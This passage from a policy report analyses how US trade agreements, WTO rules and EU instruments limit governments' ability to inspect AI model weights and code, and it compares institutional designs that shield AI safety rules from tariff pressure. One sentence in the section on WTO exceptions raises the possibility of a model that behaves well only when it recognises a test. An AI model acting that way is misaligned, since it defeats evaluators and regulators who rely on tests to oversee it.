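Jordan's agreement contains the same promises on discrimination and source code. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. Focus Malaysia's *Trade deals in limbo as ASEAN awaits ratification window* describes the Indonesian and Cambodian agreements as signed but not ratified. CCIA calls all ten agreements binding, unlike South Korea's pledge on digital services, but a signed agreement does not create its full obligations until it takes effect.

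The source-code ban in the *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (World Trade Institute) is much broader than the USMCA's. Under Article 3.4, Malaysia may not require American companies to give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. Model weights are almost certainly proprietary knowledge, and a company's method of training a model is a production process. Unpublished test results might count too. In the example, Malaysia's regulator probably could not demand the weights before release, and a developer could contest all three demands.

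The exception for investigations is narrower than the ban. As in the USMCA, it still covers only source code and algorithms expressed in source code. After an accident, the regulator could demand the code but would have no express right to the weights. It could argue that the ban doesn't apply because a request made during an investigation is not a condition for doing business, but that argument would be weaker if the law let the regulator suspend sales until the company complied. The other nine agreements have the same gap. Malaysia also has exceptions for critical infrastructure and financial supervision, so it could inspect some of the AI that helps run a power grid.

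The ban on discriminatory digital rules is harder to interpret because the agreements do not define discrimination. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* raises the questions of whether discrimination depends on a rule's effect or its intent, and whether a legitimate purpose counts in the rule's favour. If effect is enough, a computing threshold that mostly catches American developers could violate the ban. The promise on taxes covers discrimination "in law or in fact", but the promise on digital rules lacks those words. A government could therefore argue that negotiators meant to ban only rules that explicitly treat American companies differently, though the US government would probably disagree.

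Some promises target particular rules. Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6% of their local revenue into a domestic fund. Cambodia promised not to introduce a digital competition law that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce". Bangladesh agreed to remove a rule that requires companies to give encryption keys to the authorities, a change that may well make users there safer. These regulatory concessions are clear cases of trade linkage because they are written into agreements that also set tariffs, but none of them concerns testing AI models.

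The agreements also leave it largely to Washington to decide whether a partner has kept its promises. Canada could defend an AI law before a USMCA panel, but Malaysia's agreement has no panel. If the United States thinks Malaysia has broken a promise, it must seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under American law. It also remains free to impose new tariffs over unfair trade practices. The exceptions for regulators therefore protect a partner's rules only to the extent that USTR is willing to accept them.

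### Discrimination, standards and safety exceptions

Older WTO rules apply alongside these agreements. The rules on services require a country to treat suppliers from all members equally. In sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers, it must also treat them no worse than its own. A panel could examine whether an AI law puts foreign services at a disadvantage even though its wording is neutral. The government would answer that a model above the law's threshold is more dangerous than one below it and therefore not a comparable service.

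The WTO's agreement on technical barriers covers goods, so it applies to AI in a surgical robot but usually not to an online chatbot. A safety requirement must not restrict trade more than necessary, and governments must start from relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed lawful. A country that wants stricter tests than the standard requires must be ready to justify them.

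The new American agreements are tougher on this point. Malaysia must admit American goods that meet applicable US or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements", that is, without further tests or certificates. CCIA considers such clauses particularly relevant to AI-enabled technologies. If the United States has no mandatory test for the AI in a household robot, Malaysia could argue that no "applicable" American standard exists and require its own test. An exporter could reply that the robot meets every existing American rule. Ecuador and Taiwan got safer wording, under which they must accept American standards only if those standards align with international ones.

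WTO law also has general exceptions. A country may restrict trade in services if this is necessary to protect human life or health and does not discriminate arbitrarily. The USMCA and the CPTPP carry these exceptions into their digital chapters. Necessity is difficult to prove, because a panel asks whether a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well. If a regulator demanded a model's weights, the developer's government would propose testing the model through its normal interface instead. The regulator would have to explain what such tests could miss, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

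Equal treatment of domestic and foreign companies also matters. In a 2005 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals. The United States still lost in part, because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. An AI law that exempted a national champion would have the same weakness.

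The main articles of the Malaysian agreement contain no general safety exception. They recognise the parties' WTO rights, including the right to pursue "other public policy objectives", and a footnote confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* doubts that the footnote has much value.

### Whether the clauses block audits

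Critics think that bans on requiring companies to disclose source code protect those companies from scrutiny. A witness told Canada's parliament that regulators sometimes need source code and algorithms, and that the USMCA makes access "difficult or potentially impossible", according to openparliament.ca. Public Citizen, the American consumer group, says the clauses came from lobbying by technology companies that wanted to prevent domestic regulation. It also objects that the new agreements target public-interest policies that it thinks USTR wrongly labelled as trade barriers in its 2025 and 2026 reports. It contrasts those reports with the 2024 one, in which USTR recognised a sovereign right to regulate.

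Defenders reply that the clauses stop governments from extorting source code and don't interfere with investigations. USTR's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet* describes Article 19.16 as protection against forced disclosure, and ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) presents it as a safeguard for intellectual property. There is also a safety argument for the clauses, because if thirty governments each held a copy of a dangerous model's weights, a thief would need to break into only the least secure of them.

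The defenders are mostly right about accident investigations, and the critics overlook an exception in the same article when they say "impossible". The critics have a better case on routine inspection before release, where the outcome could depend entirely on what "specific" means. Inspection would also do the most good at that stage, since an investigation after an accident comes too late for the people harmed.

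Careful drafting can avoid much of the problem under the older agreements. A law can require test results from everyone and let the regulator examine a named model's code when it has a reason to. The EU AI Act does roughly this for high-risk systems. An authority can see the source code only by making a reasoned request, after finding the documents and other tests insufficient. Careful drafting helps less under the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, because their ban extends to weights and training methods.

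Opponents of an inspection duty can also use the uncertainty to discourage ministers from regulating, an effect known as regulatory chill, by warning that the duty might breach an agreement. Treaty texts cannot show how often this happens, and disputes have not shown it either, since *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* found no litigation on such measures by March 2026.

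### What happened to Malaysia's agreement

Malaysia's government at first interpreted its commitments under its new trade agreement with the United States narrowly. On the day of signing, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then trade minister, said the clause on new digital agreements was "just consultation" and did not require American approval, according to Malay Mail (2025). The text requires consultation but not approval. The trade ministry also said Malaysia could keep its service tax on digital services, according to KPMG (2025).

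The US Supreme Court then struck down the emergency tariffs that the bargain was based on. In March 2026 Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* notes that Malaysia had never ratified it. But RANE's *Malaysia, U.S., Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) points out that neither government had sent the written notice needed to end it, so its status was unclear.

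By November both governments were relying on the agreement again. USTR proposed extra tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods over industrial overcapacity, and said the rate might rise to as much as 25% if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Johari answered that total tariffs should not exceed the 19% set in the agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). USTR plans to set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027. If Malaysia proposed to inspect the weights of American models before then, Washington could use that as a reason for a higher rate without having to prove a breach.

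## Institutional designs that protect safety rules

If Malaysia decided to inspect American AI models, it could choose who enforces the inspection rule, which companies it covers and what to promise other countries. Those choices affect how easily a later government could trade the rule away. Under the earlier inequality, a government concedes when p(1 − s)T > V + R. A design therefore protects a rule if it lowers the chance of the tariff (p) or the tariff's cost (T). It also protects the rule if it raises the chance that the tariff returns after a concession (s), the rule's value to the government (V) or the harm from inviting further demands (R).

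### Statutes and independent regulators

Ministers can withdraw guidance on their own, but they need a vote in parliament to repeal a duty in a statute. The inequality has no separate term for the difficulty of winning that vote, so the simplest approach is to count it in V. The best evidence that legislation is slower to change is that American officials suspended the Affiliates Rule, an export control, within eleven days, while the EU took eight months to postpone its high-risk AI duties.

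Being written into a statute protected South Korea's AI rules less, because the science ministry held back most fines while the duties stayed in force. Parliament can narrow this gap between duties and enforcement by giving the regulator a deadline to act on complaints and requiring it to publish its reasons when it closes a case. Statutes also become outdated, and a law that named particular AI tests in 2023 would be of little use now. It is probably better to put the duty, the dangers it covers and the penalties in the statute, and leave the test methods to guidance that specialists can update.

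An independent regulator lowers T for the person making the decision. A trade minister has to worry about car exports, but a regulator with no role in tariff talks has much less reason to. Most of the evidence from trade disputes comes from cases without that separation. In September 2025, for example, the European Commission held back Google's advertising fine after its own trade commissioner raised questions.

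Central banks have a longer record. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation from 1955 to 1988, without slower growth. The economist Adam Posen replied that a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation could explain both the low inflation and the independence. The same doubt applies to AI regulators, since countries may make them independent only when safety already has strong political support.

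Independence also depends on who appoints the regulator's leaders. In January 2025 British ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates tariffs. Lawmakers could move the office's work to a separate agency, but EU case law limits how much discretion agencies can have, so the Commission might still need to approve the new agency's main decisions.

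### Courts

Judicial review can protect a safety rule by letting a court annul the concession that weakened it. The rule may then come back, which would give the trading partner a reason to bring back the tariff. The two Schrems rulings are the best evidence that courts can undo an international deal, but they took years and relied on a treaty right, and AI safety obligations have no such right behind them.

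Air pollution may be a closer comparison, because the harm is statistical and few people can prove it injured them. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, sued the British government for breaching the EU limit on nitrogen dioxide. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ordered ministers to write a new plan, and the High Court found their later plans unlawful in 2016 and 2018. A law could let safety groups sue over an AI regulator's failure to act. But judges would find it much harder to decide whether an AI risk assessment was inadequate than whether pollution exceeded the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. A missed deadline for inspecting a model would be easier to prove.

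Wider judicial review could slow enforcement as well as protect it, because companies can use the courts too. In September 2024, the EU's General Court annulled a €1.49 billion competition fine on Google.

### Thresholds and foreign audits

Thresholds set by computing power or capability lower p, because they make a finding of discrimination harder to justify. France's digital services tax and the Digital Markets Act both gave American critics evidence that drafters had chosen thresholds with particular companies in mind. The EU AI Act's computing threshold has given them less such evidence. This contrast is only weak evidence that such thresholds protect a rule, since no Section 301 case has tested one, and USTR can call a rule unreasonable even if it is neutral.

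Computing power is easy to measure but becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to do more with less of it. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. A threshold based only on computing power may also cover a small company or a university. California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids this by reserving its fuller duties for developers that pass 10²⁶ operations and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test makes those duties depend on company size again, but a foreign government that copied it could at least tell USTR that it was using an American standard.

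Accepting equivalent foreign audits also lowers p, because it removes the complaint about duplicate tests. If the foreign audits are strict, accepting them reduces V only slightly. Drug factory inspections are a good precedent. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but the arrangement never fully took effect. They revised it in 2017, and by July 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries, after assessing each one.

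The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on another country's safety checks. Europe's aviation regulator approved the plane in 2017, relying largely on its American counterpart, which had left much of the work to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, European officials insisted on their own review before letting the plane fly again. A government that accepts American AI audits should therefore keep the right to repeat some of the tests and to withdraw its acceptance. The audits that American developers have promised the White House would not yet be a good basis for such an arrangement, because they may not involve testing models.

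### Carve-outs in trade agreements

A carve-out places a subject outside a treaty's obligations or dispute procedures. It makes retaliation less likely, but only when the retaliation depends on winning a legal claim. A president who imposes a tariff under domestic law can ignore the carve-out.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2016, lets a government block investors from using the agreement's arbitration system to challenge tobacco control measures. The successor agreement kept this clause after the United States withdrew. The clause covers packaging, advertising and sales, as well as enforcement measures such as inspections, record-keeping and reporting. Other governments can still bring disputes over tobacco rules. A similar clause for AI would also need to cover enforcement, because protecting only the safety requirements themselves might leave inspections open to challenge.

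No investor seems to have challenged a tobacco rule under the agreement. That is weak evidence that the clause works, since Philip Morris had already lost its cases against Australia and Uruguay before the agreement took effect. The clause also drew political opposition from Mitch McConnell of tobacco-growing Kentucky, then the Republican leader in the US Senate.

Financial regulation has a broader carve-out in the WTO's rules on services. Governments may take measures "for prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors or keeping the financial system stable, but may not use them to evade their commitments. In a dispute between Panama and Argentina, a WTO panel said in 2015 that the danger need not be imminent. That reading would suit AI rules well, since they mostly concern accidents that have not happened. The panel still rejected Argentina's defence because it saw no rational connection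 between the measures and the risks they supposedly addressed. Argentina won the case on appeal for a different reason.

Some carve-outs allow retaliation by design. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement exempts Canada's cultural industries, but if a Canadian measure would break the agreement without that exemption, the United States may respond with a measure of "equivalent commercial effect". An AI carve-out with the same condition would protect a Canadian safety rule from a dispute panel, but the United States could still respond with tariffs.

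### Promises not to weaken standards

In many trade agreements, members promise not to weaken labour or environmental protection to attract trade or investment. A member that dilutes a rule then risks a complaint from another member, a consequence that fits best under R. Two labour cases show that the outcome of a complaint depends heavily on how the promise is worded.

The first case under such a clause to reach a panel was against Guatemala, which had promised the United States and several Central American countries that it would enforce its labour laws. American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008, and the panel ruled in June 2017. It found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight workplaces, affecting 74 dismissed workers. The United States still lost, because the agreement covered only a "sustained or recurring" failure "in a manner affecting trade". The panel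 required proof that the failures gave exporters a competitive advantage, and found it for only one employer.

The EU did better against South Korea in January 2021. South Korea had promised to respect freedom of association, and the EU did not have to show that a breach affected trade. The panel found that South Korean law wrongly kept some self-employed and dismissed workers out of unions. It found no breach of the separate promise to work towards ratifying international labour conventions, even though South Korea had been slow to do so.

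The panel could not impose sanctions, but South Korea changed its union law in December 2020, while the case was pending, and ratified three conventions in April 2021. The case probably helped, but President Moon Jae-in had also promised the ratifications in his 2017 campaign.

An AI promise should therefore be worded like the Korean commitment, or like the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, under which a panel presumes that a labour failure affected trade unless the accused country proves otherwise. The choice of partner matters even more. If the United States demanded that a partner weaken its AI law, it would not complain when the partner did so. A useful promise would therefore have to be made to a third country, as in an agreement between the EU and Japan. No major agreement yet contains an enforceable promise of this kind about AI testing.

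### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument lowers p by letting the EU threaten countermeasures against a country that uses trade pressure to force a policy change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines coercion as applying or threatening a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a "particular act". The act can be any decision by an EU body, so a tariff threat over a single AI Office investigation could qualify. The procedure has four main steps.

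1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally within four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the member governments in the Council to confirm this. At least 15 of the 27, representing 65% of the EU's population, must agree, normally within ten weeks.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are justified.
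4. The Commission adopts countermeasures after consulting a committee of national officials. They normally take effect within three months, which leaves time for a settlement.

At those limits, the whole process takes about fifteen months. Officials can move faster, and if the other country has only threatened a measure, the EU can prepare countermeasures that begin the same day the measure does. Beyond tariffs, the EU could restrict services, investment, intellectual property rights and access to public contracts, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*. American companies sell the EU more services than they buy from it, so restricting services gives the EU leverage that tariffs on goods would not. The countermeasures must not exceed the injury to the EU.

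The EU had never triggered the instrument by January 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland*, and does not appear to have done so since. It came close to using it over the American tariffs of April 2025, the German Marshall Fund reports. It also considered using it over China's controls on rare earths but chose dialogue, according to Euronews.

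The vote in the second step is a large part of the explanation. A trading partner can concentrate its pressure on a few countries, and the others then have little reason to risk a trade war for them. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (November 2026) counted 27 public episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. No episode directly affected more than seven countries, and 12 of the EU's 27 members did not appear in any of them.

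The paper proposes that the Commission alone make the finding of coercion, while governments keep control over the response. That would probably make the instrument easier to use. But governments insisted on a vote on the finding, and the Council of the EU's lawyers advised in 2022 that the Council should take part because the finding affects foreign relations.

Changing the procedure would not remove governments' fear of the consequences. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the main constraint is political rather than technical. Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, so the two papers are not independent. The German Marshall Fund similarly points to Europe's dependence on American technology and its need for cooperation on Ukraine. The Commission plans a solidarity mechanism, due in December 2026, for countries that face coercion. Compensating the targeted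 industries could lower T for their governments and make those governments more willing to resist.

The instrument may deter threats even when it isn't used. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, then said he would not impose them "for now", according to Chatham House's *Trump’s Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026). European leaders had been discussing the instrument, but they also had a separate package of countermeasures against €93 billion of American goods. The suspension of that package was due to expire on 7 February, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. Talk of a compromise over Greenland may also have prompted Trump's retreat, so it is hard to say how much the instrument contributed.

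It is also unclear whether the instrument covers an offer to lower an existing tariff. Schild's *US Coercion and EU Responses* describes Lutnick's demands over steel as coercion and says the EU could use the instrument against them. Washington could reply that it imposed the steel tariff for national security and was only offering to remove it. The Commission would have a good answer if US officials kept the tariff high mainly to change European law, but it might struggle to persuade 15 governments that they had.

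### Conditions on the EU's tariff cuts

The European Parliament found another way to discourage threats when it approved the EU's side of the Turnberry deal. According to its *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*, the trade committee twice postponed a vote on the tariff cuts, first over Greenland and then after the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. The delays gave members time to demand safeguards.

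The European Union's *Regulation on the adjustment of customs duties on imports of certain goods* (2026) lets the Commission suspend tariff cuts on American goods if the United States breaks the deal, targets European companies or otherwise disrupts trade. The Commission can also act on "sufficient indication" that the United States will do any of these things. None of these grounds mentions digital rules, but a new American tariff over an AI law could fit several of them. The Commission can also restore duties if a surge in American imports seriously harms European producers. All the cuts in the main regulation expire at the end of 2029 unless lawmakers renew them. A recital states that access to the EU market depends on complying with EU law, which makes it harder to claim that the deal exempted American companies.

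Parliament's stricter March version would have made the EU's tariff cuts depend on lower American duties on products made from steel and ended the cuts in March 2028, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The European Parliament backs unpopular U.S. trade deal*. The final law instead lets the Commission restore duties on American iron, steel and aluminium goods if the American tariff on such products still exceeds 15% on 31 December 2026.

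These safeguards lower p, since American exporters could lose their better access to Europe if Washington imposed a new tariff. They may also lower s, because Washington would have more to lose by bringing a tariff back after a deal. A lower s could make a concession on a digital rule look safer, which would work against protecting the rule.

Nobody knows yet whether the Commission would use its new power. Bernd Lange, who chairs Parliament's trade committee, wrote in *Neue US-Zölle* on 25 November that the Commission must use it if Washington breaks its commitments. But the decision belongs to the Commission, and a committee of national officials can block it. The steel deadline at the end of December is an early test of whether the Commission is willing to act, but not of whether it would defend a digital rule.

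### Shared standards and the Montreal Protocol

If several countries require the same AI tests, persuading one of them to drop the tests saves developers very little. The trading partner therefore has less to gain from a threat, which lowers p. Shared rules can also remove trade disputes within the group. According to *Free allocation alignment underpins UK-EU mutual CBAM accord* (Silva, 2026), Britain and the EU plan to exempt each other's goods from their carbon border charges, though the EU's exemption still needs legislation.

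A large group can still give way, as the other G7 countries did over the global minimum tax. Shared standards also tend to be weak at first, because the least willing member has to accept them. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has this problem because it would need American agreement. A smaller group could start without the United States and promise to respond together to a threat against any member. The Anti-Coercion Instrument already lets the European Commission coordinate with other countries that face similar pressure.

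Trade measures can also push standards up. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 its members banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the agreement. They later banned CFC exports to those countries and imports from them of many products containing CFCs. A country outside the agreement could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits. Staying out or leaving therefore meant losing trade, which raised V for every government in the agreement.

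Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world stopped nearly all CFC production. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the protocol's trade measures. The agreement also succeeded because developing countries got extra time and money to comply, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

An AI agreement could similarly exclude models from countries that do not require safety testing, but admit any developer that passes the tests. It would be much harder to enforce without the United States. The US government supported the Montreal Protocol, and US companies could profit from the substitutes, but today a ban on untested American models might deprive members of most leading AI systems. Customs officers also could not stop a model at the border, because people can download it or use it over the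 internet. If the United States joined, the agreement would be far more credible, and the US government would have less reason to attack other members' testing laws.

### Protection for bad rules

These designs also protect rules that are badly written or protectionist. Foreign pressure sometimes improves policy. It helped open Japan's rice market and led Bangladesh to promise to drop its rule on encryption keys. AI rules are especially likely to need correction, because lawmakers are writing them before anyone knows which duties prevent the most harm. An independent regulator with a fixed mandate could keep enforcing a useless test for years, and large developers might even support the test if its cost kept out smaller rivals.

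A sunset date makes a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. This removes bad rules, but it can also remove good ones when parliament is divided. The US ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A sunset date also shows a trading partner when to apply pressure, as the expiry dates in the US–China truce do.

A review clause usually suits a safety duty better. It requires officials to publish evidence on how the rule is working, but the rule continues unless lawmakers change it. The 2024 EU AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to evaluate it by August 2029 and every four years after that. That is slow for AI, so technical thresholds need more frequent reviews. Officials should have to publish their technical reasons for any change and disclose requests from foreign governments. Foreign companies could also submit evidence, which would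 let them challenge a wasteful test without a tariff threat.

The objection applies more strongly to fixing detailed tests and numerical thresholds in law than to a general duty to test dangerous models, which is likely to remain useful as the methods change. Lawmakers can make that duty hard to change while leaving the details easier to revise.

The table lists the designs roughly from strongest evidence to weakest. The evidence column covers whether a design worked in the cases above, and the last column covers how well it would suit AI safety obligations now.

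| Design | Main effect in the inequality | Strength of evidence | Fit with AI safety obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade measures that raise standards | Raises V | Strong for ozone, with other causes | Poor without the United States |
| Judicial review | Raises s | Strong, but slow | Poor until safety groups can sue over clear duties |
| Duties in statute | Raises V | Moderate | Good for the duty, poor for test methods |
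| Equivalent foreign audits | Lowers p | Moderate, from medicine inspections | Good if the audits test models and officials can repeat them |
| Independent regulator | Lowers T for the decision-maker | Moderate for central banks, weak for trade | Good, but the EU's AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Promises not to weaken standards | Raises R | Mixed, one failure and one partial success | Moderate if made to a third country |
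| Shared standards | Lowers p | Mixed | Good, but hard to agree |
| Compute or capability thresholds | Lowers p | Weak | Good, with frequent updates |
| Carve-outs | Lowers p for treaty claims only | Weak | Moderate, no help against unilateral tariffs |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | Lowers p | Weak, apparently never used | Moderate, covers single enforcement decisions |
| Conditions on tariff cuts | Lowers p, may also lower s | Weak, too new | Moderate, does not name digital rules |
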